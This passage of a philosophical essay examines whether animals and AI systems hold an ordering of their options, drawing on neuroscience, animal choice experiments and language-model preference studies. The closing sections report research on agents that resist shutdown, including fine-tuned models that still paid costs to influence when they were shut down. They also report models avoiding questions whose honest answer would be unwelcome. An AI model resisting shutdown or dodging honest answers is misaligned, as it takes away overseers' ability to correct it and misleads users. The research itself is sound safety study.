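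Unqualified, this argument implies that animals represent the values of all their options consistently. Spurrett concedes that none of them do, partly because the machinery for it would take a lot of resources. Nerve cells have a limited range, so they encode a stimulus relative to a shifting baseline. If they encode value in the same way, adding a poor option can shrink the represented difference between two good ones. Animals may also save effort by grouping their options, choosing between foraging and resting, for example, without comparing any particular foraging trip with a rest. A newborn's first attempts to feed may involve no comparison. The brain also probably evaluates options in several places at once, and these evaluations can conflict.

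Spurrett gives the example of an omnivore, which would probably rank its foods finely but have much cruder ways of switching between feeding and other activities. It would have an ordering of its foods, with gaps almost everywhere else.

### Neurons that follow value

The best evidence that brains represent an ordering of options comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices.

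*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* describes one such experiment with two monkeys. A monkey looks at the centre of a screen, and after half a second a set of coloured squares appears on each side. The colour of the squares shows the type of juice and their number shows the amount. After another second or two, the monkey looks towards the set it wants and receives the juice.

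Varying the amounts offered reveals an exchange rate. In an example from Harvard's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey generally prefers grape juice to apple juice, but when offered one unit of grape or three units of apple, it chooses each half the time. One unit of grape is therefore worth three units of apple to this monkey. The experimenters can then express the value of every offer in units of apple juice and look for neurons whose activity varies with that value.

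They found three types of neuron. At the exchange rate above, and assuming the monkey takes the better offer, the neurons would encode the following.

| Offer | Offer value, grape | Offer value, apple | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | 3 | 5 | 5 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 5 apple | 6 | 5 | 6 | Grape |

The neurons responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to look to get it. They therefore seem to encode the value of the juice, not of the eye movement.

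*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews evidence that the activity of neurons in this area also reflects delay, probability and physical effort. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity varied with the value implied by this trade-off. This matters because juice and pictures satisfy different desires, whereas two juices might be compared simply as drinks.

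Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also connect the neurons to transitivity. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007) that the neurons encoded the value of a juice in the same way whatever the alternative was. A monkey that always chose by fixed values like these would never choose in a cycle.

None of this shows that monkeys use these values to choose. As Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine, "value signals can guide all sorts of behaviors, not just choice". Experiments that interfere with the area are more informative:

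- Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report a study by Camille and colleagues in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex chose between combinations of foods. They violated transitivity significantly more often than similar people without the damage.
- Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence the lateral orbital area, a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, in mice. The exchange rate between two juices then changed erratically, and the mice chose less consistently.
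- *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation established a causal link between the offer values in this area and monkeys' choices.
- In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weaker stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of the juices without altering the values of the offers.

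Similar results in people come mostly from brain imaging. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices to test whether the brain values different kinds of reward on one scale. In their review *The root of all value* (2012), they conclude that a few brain areas appear to do this. Their meta-analysis points mainly to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. According to Spurrett, the review also covers studies in which activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper structure, rose with the value of money, consumer goods, food and social reputation.

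### Preferences without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv doubt that any of this activity represents value, which they define as a single number for an item's worth on a scale common to all goods. They argue that a person may know she prefers an orange to an apple without consulting such a number, or even a universal ranking. A very thirsty person, for example, can take an orange rather than a car without working out what either is worth to her.

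The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point about economic models, using the example of a good billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry but needn't know any. Hayden and Niv think many neuroscientists have treated an as-if theory as a description of what the brain does.

People could choose in several ways without working out the total value of each option. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first, and consider size only if the rents are about the same. Or she might take whichever flat is best on the most features. When experimenters let people choose what information to uncover, people tend to look at one feature of every option before moving to the next. This would be an odd way to work out the total value of each option in turn.

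The brain might also learn what to do directly, without learning what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv describe a well-known model with an actor and a critic. The critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic expected. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has learned to take one of the two best actions, but its weights only separate that action from the rest. They don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

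Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between options from different pairs. Suppose the worse rewarding option pays £1 a quarter of the time, and the better punishing option costs £1 a quarter of the time. The first is worth 25p on average and the second −25p, but people tended to choose options like the second because they had got used to favouring them within their own pair.

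This is hard to reconcile with people storing the value of every option on a single scale. But they could still store each option's value relative to the pair in which they learned it, which would rank the options within each pair.

The actor also weakens Spurrett's argument that the ability to learn from reward is a sign that an animal has preferences. Researchers have found this ability in bees, flies, cockroaches, ants, crabs and octopus-like molluscs as well as in vertebrates. But the policy-gradient learner described earlier learns from reward without storing the expected value of any action. Even a learner with a critic may store values for whole situations and not for the options within them. Reward learning therefore shows that an animal responds to how good results are, but not that it ranks its options.

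Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, also reject a universal currency, but for a different reason. They think people compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as how good someone is as a teacher. Suppose a university has two candidates for a post. One scores 62 for research and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. The selectors can rank them as researchers or as teachers, but according to Walasek and Brown, no higher scale determines whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in research outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

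They also dispute the idea that evolution must have given us a common scale because everything ultimately serves reproduction. People may have evolved a liking for symmetrical faces and another for high-calorie drinks without evolving any way to trade one against the other. Spurrett argues that trading them off would help, but allows that the machinery needed may have been too burdensome for selection to favor.

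If people can't measure one covering value against another, they may have to compare options by counting how many values each one wins on. Walasek and Brown illustrate the consequences with an example of three apartments.

| Feature | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

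Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who prefers whichever apartment in a pair wins on more features will therefore have cyclic preferences, even though she ranks all three consistently on each feature.

### What each side predicts

The two sides make different predictions about both neurons and choices.

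| Test | If animals choose by a fixed common scale | If they compare options in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Change the alternative to an option | The encoded value of the option stays the same | Activity may depend on the alternative |
| Offer a new combination of two small rewards | The brain responds as it does to one reward of the same total value | Nothing guarantees this |
| Make an option more popular without making it worth more | The encoded value stays the same | Activity follows the new preference |
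| Offer every pair from three options | No cycles, apart from errors | Cycles are possible |
| Add a third option | No change in the preference between the first two | The preference may change or reverse |

Evidence is mixed on whether neurons respond differently to a reward when the alternative changes. In an early experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could have had a better one, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think these neurons encode which option the monkey prefers, not how much each is worth.

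Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the neurons encode value but adapt to the range on offer. Suppose a neuron can add up to 20 spikes a second to its normal rate. If the values in an experiment run from 0 to 10, a reward worth 5 adds 10 spikes a second. If they run only from 0 to 5, the same reward adds 20. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range doesn't alter monkeys' preferences, so something later in the circuit must correct for it. I think this is a good reply when the range changes between blocks of trials, because full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. It is less convincing when a neuron's response depends on the other option in the same trial.

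*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports such dependence in monkeys that saw two offers one after the other. Many neurons responded to the second offer by encoding the difference in value between the two. Hayden and Niv regard activity of this kind as the result of a comparison. The brain may have valued both offers and then subtracted one value from the other, but it could also have compared them feature by feature. For example, the forager's patch A beats patch C by 6 for food and loses by 4 for safety, so the forager can work out that A is better by 2 without computing a total for either patch. This method avoids valuing whole options but still needs a common currency for food and safety.

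Hayden and Niv think the most direct test of whether neurons encode value would be to add rewards together. If they do, two signals for 0.1 millilitres of juice each should together produce the same response as one signal for 0.2. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this. An experiment with bundles of two juices, *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, comes fairly close. Of 424 neurons, 272 changed their activity during the task, and 98 of these encoded the value of the chosen bundle. In 82 of the 98, the response changed as the monkeys became sated. But the experimenters inferred the value of each bundle from the monkeys' choices, so the neurons' activity could still reflect preference rather than value.

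Hayden and Niv consider this problem insurmountable. If neurons always follow the animal's preferences, nothing shows that they encode value rather than preference. If they don't, it is unclear what the experimenters mean by value. Hayden and Niv also report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when experimenters alter people's preferences by methods that shouldn't affect what the options are worth.

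This is a serious objection to calling the activity economic value, but a less serious one to calling it an ordering. If neurons encode which juice a monkey prefers, and stimulating them changes what it takes, then the monkey represents an ordering of the juices on the menu. The necessity claim requires only an ordering, not numerical values. Hayden and Niv's alternatives would undermine the idea that the monkey carries one ordering from menu to menu.

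Walasek and Brown's objection has a similar limit. They point out that neurons might encode how well an option satisfies one covering value, which is plausible for two juices but less so for juice and pictures, or for money and food. They reply that simple rules can mimic a common scale. For example, someone who always decides by the feature on which the options differ most could make choices that look as if she had added everything up. Padoa-Schioppa objects that this rule can't handle options of different kinds, because it has to compare the spread of one feature with that of another. An animal already needs some way of measuring juice and pictures together to decide whether two options differ more in one or the other.

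### Would separate values need an arbiter?

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav has a more general argument for a common scale. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, reports a talk in which Shenhav proposed that a single quantity, affect, drives all motivated behaviour. Affect is how good or bad something feels, and Shenhav thinks every perception has some, even if it is close to neutral.

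According to Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis, people and animals represent a few situations they might soon be in, how each would feel, and what they could do to make each more or less likely. They then move towards what they expect to feel better and away from what they expect to feel worse. Hadi illustrates this with a chicken that has a fox on its side of the road and food on the other. The chicken crosses without first having to select crossing the road as a goal. Shenhav thinks what we call goals emerge from this process.

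He compares the process to a method used in self-driving cars, which plan a short way ahead, act and then plan again. The process doesn't need a ranking of everything the animal could ever do. Many possibilities have no effect until they come to mind. Someone listening to a talk isn't constantly deciding to stay, but if she thinks of walking out, she immediately feels how awful it would be. In one of his laboratory's studies, people listed what they hoped to do the next day and how they would feel if they did or didn't do it. Bad feelings about not doing something were a better predictor of what they pursued than good feelings about doing it.

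Shenhav argues for a single quantity on the grounds that separate ones would need an arbiter. Suppose one system in the brain pursues pleasure and another pursues information. When they favour different actions, an arbiter has to decide between them. If the arbiter weighs pleasure against information, it uses a common scale. If it decides in some other way, we seem to have explained choice by assuming another chooser inside the brain. Shenhav allows that separate systems might manage without an arbiter, but only if they met criteria he considers very hard to satisfy.

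The obvious alternative to ranking options is competition between them. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of honeybees picks a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways, including size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. If she finds the site good enough, she returns and signals its quality to the other bees. The sites then compete for supporters, and a site with more supporters attracts still more.

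Suppose that two sites start with 10 supporters each. Supporters of the better site increase by 30 per cent an hour and those of the other by 20 per cent, and the swarm goes to the first site to reach 35. After five hours, the sites have

10 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 37 and 10 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 25

supporters, so the swarm goes to the better site. No bee has compared the two sites, and there is no arbiter.

The brain may work in a similar way. Spurrett discusses the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's proposal that several partly specified actions compete until one wins. The body's structure can force a result, because an eye can't turn up and down at once. The circuits that control eye movements prevent such conflicts. In monkeys, activity in these circuits before a movement varies with how much reward the animal expects from it.

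I think these examples refute the claim that separate systems need an arbiter, but they don't entirely remove the common scale. Bees that support different sites still have to affect the same thing, the number of supporters at each site. Similarly, if hunger pushes an animal towards a patch and fear pushes it away, both have to act on the same thing, and the stronger one determines what the animal does. The animal then has a common scale of influence, though nothing in it has to represent how much food is worth in terms of safety. Shenhav himself accepts that separate outcomes can each influence an action without an overall map of values. The sea slug doesn't need even a common scale of influence, because its hormone stops it eating however hungry it is.

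Competition between drives does not guarantee good choices. If fear is always too strong, the animal will starve near food. Evolution or learning has to adjust the strengths of the drives, and this may be why an animal with no common scale of value can behave as if it had one. The swarm's recruitment rates do rank the two sites, and this ranking helps determine where the swarm goes. But the scouts' reports are only weakly related to a site's overall quality, and early luck can grow into a large lead, so the swarm may rank the same sites differently next time.

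### Bees and jays

An animal's choices can show whether it has a stable ordering even if we know nothing about its brain. Animals rarely take the same option every time, so biologists usually say that an animal prefers one option to another if it chooses that option significantly more than half the time. They can then offer several pairs of options to test for transitivity, which requires that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They can also test for the independence of added options by checking whether a third option changes the preference between the first two.

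Cycles can easily appear by chance. Suppose an animal has no preference among three options and chooses at random once from each pair. Two of the 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice are cycles, so a quarter of such animals would seem intransitive. Experimenters therefore need to record many choices from each pair.

For *Intransitivity of Preferences in Honey Bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir offered bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar they held. A deeper flower takes more work, so a bee may have to weigh effort against food. Some of the bees had intransitive preferences, and Shafir inferred that they evaluated flowers by comparing them with each other rather than by giving each a fixed value.

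Thomas Waite (2001) reports a similar result in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*. The jays could take one raisin from 28 centimetres inside a tube, two raisins from 42 centimetres or three from 56. They preferred one raisin to two and two raisins to three, apparently because they disliked going further into the tube. Transitivity requires that they also prefer one raisin to three, but they did not.

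A simple rule would lead to such violations. Suppose a jay takes the nearer food unless the other tube holds at least two more raisins. If larger amounts are farther away, it takes one raisin over two and two over three, but three over one. The jay is comparing distances and amounts sensibly, and it doesn't need a value for each option.

In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays* (2002), Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed how strongly honeybees and gray jays preferred one of the original two options to the other. This conflicts with the idea that each option has a fixed value for the animal, even if its choices between pairs of options are transitive.

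These results might still be compatible with an ordering. An animal's needs can change during an experiment, so it may have one ordering when hungry and another when full. Spurrett also mentions the philosopher Samir Okasha, who discusses situations in which intransitive choices would arguably serve an animal best. For example, if finding a third source of food means that food will probably be plentiful tomorrow, an animal may have good reason to take fewer risks today. The animal would then be ranking whole situations, but as we saw with Maurice, any choices can fit an ordering if we may split options as finely as we like. To test such an explanation, we would have to show that the animal also responds to the difference between the situations in other ways.

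### A chooser without neurons

The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell, often large enough to see, that spreads out in search of food. It has no neurons, but it chooses between foods and avoids bright light. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, made it choose between eating well and staying in the dark.

When Latty and Beekman offered the slime mould foods in pairs, its preferences were transitive, so an ordering fits these choices. The researchers then tested whether adding an option would change a preference. One disc held 3 per cent oatmeal and was in the dark, while another held 5 per cent and was brightly lit. When these were the only two options, slime moulds chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a dark disc with 1 per cent oatmeal, few slime moulds chose it, but most now chose the dark 3 per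 cent disc over the lit one.

The slime mould therefore satisfied transitivity but violated independence. If we count two discs as both chosen when the mould went to each about equally often, it also violated the expansion condition, because it chose both discs when offered only those two but mostly rejected one of them when there was a third.

A gap in the slime mould's ordering can't explain this. When the forager broke the same condition, it rejected patch D because the added patch C was better. For that explanation to work here, the added disc would have to be better than the lit one. But the dark 3 per cent disc is better than the added disc, since it has more food and no more light. By transitivity, it would also be better than the lit disc, and the slime mould would have preferred it from the start. So no complete or partial ordering of the three discs fits all the choices.

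Latty and Beekman conclude that comparative valuation may be very widespread among living things, since it doesn't require a brain. People show the same effect. Walasek and Brown think the added option changes which covering value people have in mind, and predict that the effect will disappear if an experimenter tells them which feature matters. This explanation doesn't seem to fit a slime mould. Spurrett's suggestion that organisms encode value relative to a shifting baseline might fit better, because single cells also adapt to the strength of what they sense. But adaptation that only shrinks or stretches the differences between options can't by itself turn a tie into a clear preference. The third disc must also have made light matter more, or food matter less.

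### Which orderings are inside the animal?

The monkeys in these experiments represent an ordering of the juices. Their neurons' activity tracks the ordering when the experimenters change the amounts, and stimulating the neurons changes what the monkeys choose. It is much less clear that one ordering covers everything a monkey might do. No juice experiment shows that a monkey compares a drink with grooming a friend or running from a leopard, and Spurrett gives good reasons to expect gaps in the ordering between such different activities. The human studies cover a wider range of goods, but they rely more on correlations, which are easier to explain without values.

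The evidence for bees, jays and slime moulds is almost entirely behavioural, so it can show at most that they choose as if they ordered their options. Some experiments don't show even that, if we describe the options by the food and how hard it is to get. The organisms may still represent comparisons between the options in each choice. A jay that follows the raisin rule registers which tube holds more and which food is nearer, and uses both facts. It ranks the tubes by each feature but has no lasting overall ranking of them.

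Nearly all the violations involve options that are better in one way and worse in another. Presumably a jay would rather have three raisins nearby than one far away, and a slime mould would rather have more oatmeal than less at the same level of light. An observer can therefore give each of them a partial ordering like the forager's. This is enough for the weak necessity claim that every agent has at least a partial as-if ordering. But the partial ordering doesn't rank the options that the experiments were designed to study, and the jay and the slime mould choose between those too.

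## Do artificial systems rank their options?

Some artificial systems are designed to store a ranking of their options. Anyone with access to the memory can read that ranking directly, whereas experimenters have to infer an animal's ranking from its neurons or its choices.

### A ranking in a table

Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the course of action with the largest return, the total reward along the way, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Designers usually discount later rewards. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) interprets discounting as a chance of "dying" at every step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the learner values the future as if that chance were 10 per cent.

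A value-based learner stores an estimate, for each action in each situation, of the return it will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. When it isn't experimenting, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction turns left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a corridor where its best action has an estimate of 2. Turning left now looks worth

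1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The robot's old estimate was 5. If it moves each estimate halfway towards the latest evidence, the new one is

5 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 5) = 3.9.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 5 | 3.9 |
| Go straight on | 4 | 4 |
| Turn right | 2 | 2 |

Next time the robot goes straight on, and if a barrier blocks the way, it turns left. This ordering is represented, because the robot stores the numbers and uses them to choose its actions, and an engineer could change its route by changing one of them. Like any ordering by single numbers, it is complete and transitive. The differences between the estimates are also meaningful, because all the estimates measure discounted reward. In larger systems, a neural network replaces the table and outputs a number for each action. The policy-gradient learner in an earlier example had no such numbers, so only some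 reinforcement learners rank their options in this way.

### Fitting a ranking to a language model

Language models have no built-in table of this kind. They score every word or part of a word that could come next, but these scores rank continuations by probability, much as habit strengths rank a rat's actions by how often it has taken them. The scores don't directly rank the tasks or events that the words describe.

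In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers of 23 language models reflected a ranking of events. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and used a program to select the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each event.

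Models don't always give the same answer twice. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)],

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For example, if a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

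Mazeika and colleagues fitted a set of utilities to each model's answers, and these utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

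These results are good evidence that an ordering fits the answers of large models, with some noise. The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model answers, but an agent that considers many outcomes equally good may answer indecisively even though its ordering is complete, and an agent with a gap in its ordering still has to answer "A" or "B". The low rate of cycles may also be partly due to the variety of the outcomes. The jays broke transitivity when distance and amount conflicted, and many random triples probably don't involve such a close trade-off.

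### Changing the question

A model's ranking may also depend on how the experimenter asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion-survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's responses by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in people's answers.

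Models also judged pairs of job-application letters with similar content but different cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues revisited this finding by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such answers largely result from the question's format.

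This conclusion doesn't follow from the missing middle option alone. A single ordering could put "No preference" first and the countries below it, so that the model picks its highest-ranked country when "No preference" is unavailable. The model may also have learned in training to answer "No preference" regardless of what it would choose if it had to. The reversed scales are a bigger problem for the idea of a single ordering, because the possible answers stayed the same and only their layout changed. An ordering can explain that difference only if we count the layout as part of the option.

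Newer models may choose more consistently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 language models on risky choices. The order of the options and whether the question described gains or losses affected the choices of conversational models, but not those of models trained to reason. Comparisons between related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. These results do not show that reasoning models are equally consistent on questions without a calculable answer, such as the value of lives in different countries.

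### Making models do what they choose

A model's stated ranking might also have no influence on what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They generally chose the smaller number more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when the outputs were the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred questions meant to prompt the kind of essay they write when free to write anything, and they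 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Part of this trend comes from models that favour whichever option appears first or second. If a model always takes the first option and the experimenter randomises the order, its choices between tasks look random, so a quarter of the triples of tasks form cycles. Without the models with a strong bias of this kind, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks, such as those of an estate agent or an engineer, it weakened to −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

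Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for a measure of coherence. But a model that always takes the first option is choosing without using any ranking of the tasks, rather than ranking them inconsistently.

In other experiments, rankings were less closely connected to behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies to the choices of seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The rankings predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. But Wang and colleagues report that using these preferences as incentives for better work had no reliable effect. The models may use a ranking only when asked to compare options,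 or they may have already been working as well as they could, or not have treated the incentive as real.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final rounds of games, where they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. Errors about the partner's payoff or the environment varied in size with the game and the model. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to similar questions may therefore predict its other behaviour badly.

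### Looking for the ranking inside

To test whether a language model represents an ordering, researchers can record its activity and then interfere with it, roughly as others did with monkeys. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma and Qwen choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that would match the utilities. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which they call the preference vector. On tasks they had not used to find this vector, the weighted sum correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

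A correlation could arise because the vector encodes a task's topic rather than how much the model favours it. Two further tests make this less likely. When the prompt included an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the scores of tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues also added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, which could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

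The evidence that Gemma represents an ordering of tasks is therefore strong. Gilg and colleagues report this control over choices only for Gemma, so the evidence for Qwen is mostly correlational. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests it encodes something broader than a preference between tasks.

The ordering also changes with the character the model plays. The vector scored responses to harmless requests above responses to harmful ones when Gemma acted as a helpful assistant, but the order reversed when the prompt told it to play an evil character. A system trained only to represent the meaning of text did not show this reversal. Gemma seems to reuse part of the same mechanism for different characters, even though the ranking changes.

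### Agents trained to leave options unranked

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out to train agents to lack some preferences, hoping to prevent advanced agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an earlier argument of Thornley's about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or stop it from being pressed. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, and concludes that an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do more good by staying on.

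Thornley and colleagues want an agent to have preferences between courses of events in which it is shut down at the same time, but not between those in which it is shut down at different times. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 1 or a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 3. It should always choose the 2 over the 1, but choose at random between the 3 and either of the others. By the small-improvement argument, this agent leaves the 3 unranked against the other two rather than ranking it as equal to them.

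To produce this pattern, Thornley and colleagues put the agent through a series of runs in the same small grid and reduce its reward for repeating a run length. The reward for a coin worth *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

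Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can. It gets a reward of 1 on the first run, then 0.95 on the second if it repeats the length or 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs. If it always chooses the same length, it gets 1.95 in total, whereas choosing each length with probability 0.5 earns an average of just over 2. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward always chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

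Standard value-based methods can't learn to choose at random, which is a reason to use a policy-gradient method instead. A delivery robot trained with a value-based method, for example, would always take the action with the highest estimated value, so its ranking would leave no options unranked.

The agents in the first experiments learned the intended pattern, but each was tested in the same grid it had trained in. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested agents in new grids. "Usefulness" below is the share of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent chooses between run lengths, and is 1 when it chooses evenly between two lengths.

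| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained with A2C, another standard method | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The PPO and A2C agents were 11 and 18 per cent more useful, respectively, than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the PPO and A2C agents did better because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

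Whether the agents act well depends partly on how usefulness is defined. An agent that collects a coin worth 2 on half its runs and a coin worth 4 on the others has a usefulness of 1, even though it averages 3 and could have had 4 every time. It does badly if judged by the total value of its coins, but it never makes a mistake by the preferences it was meant to acquire, because it always takes a maximal option.

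The reward divides each coin's value by the highest value available for that run length, so the best short run and the best long run earn the same. This could suggest that the agents have ties instead of gaps, but which runs earn the same depends on the menu. When the menu has short runs to coins worth 1 and 2 and a long run to a coin worth 3, an ideally trained agent would never take the coin worth 1 and would take the coin worth 3 half the time. If the coin worth 2 were removed, the agent would take the coin worth 1 half the time. No complete ordering of the three runs fits this behaviour, for the same reason that none fitted the forager's choice of patches, but a partial ordering does. The experiments measure only behaviour, so the agent might still be calculating a menu-dependent score with ties.

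Gambles are a harder test, because an agent outside a simple grid can rarely choose exactly when it will be shut down. Suppose an agent expects 2 coins from a short run and 8 from a long one, with an even chance of each. For one coin, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90 per cent. An agent that maximises coins will pay, since

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4,

which is more than the 5 it expects otherwise. Thornley and colleagues want an agent that ignores the change in probabilities. According to Cullen and colleagues, such an agent compares the sums over the two lengths, 2 + 8 = 10 and 1 + 7 = 8, and keeps its coin.

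A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues let the models give something up to influence when shutdown happened, a choice their training had not included. The training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. It clearly carried over to the new choice, but the models still gave something up quite often to influence a matter they were meant to have no preference about.

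These systems are small and their tasks are simple, but they show that an artificial system can pursue a goal competently within each run length while behaving as if it did not rank the lengths against each other. If they count as agents, they are a counterexample to the claim that every agent's behaviour fits a complete ordering of its options, but not to the claim that every agent has a partial ordering.

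### Rigid preferences as a degree of agency

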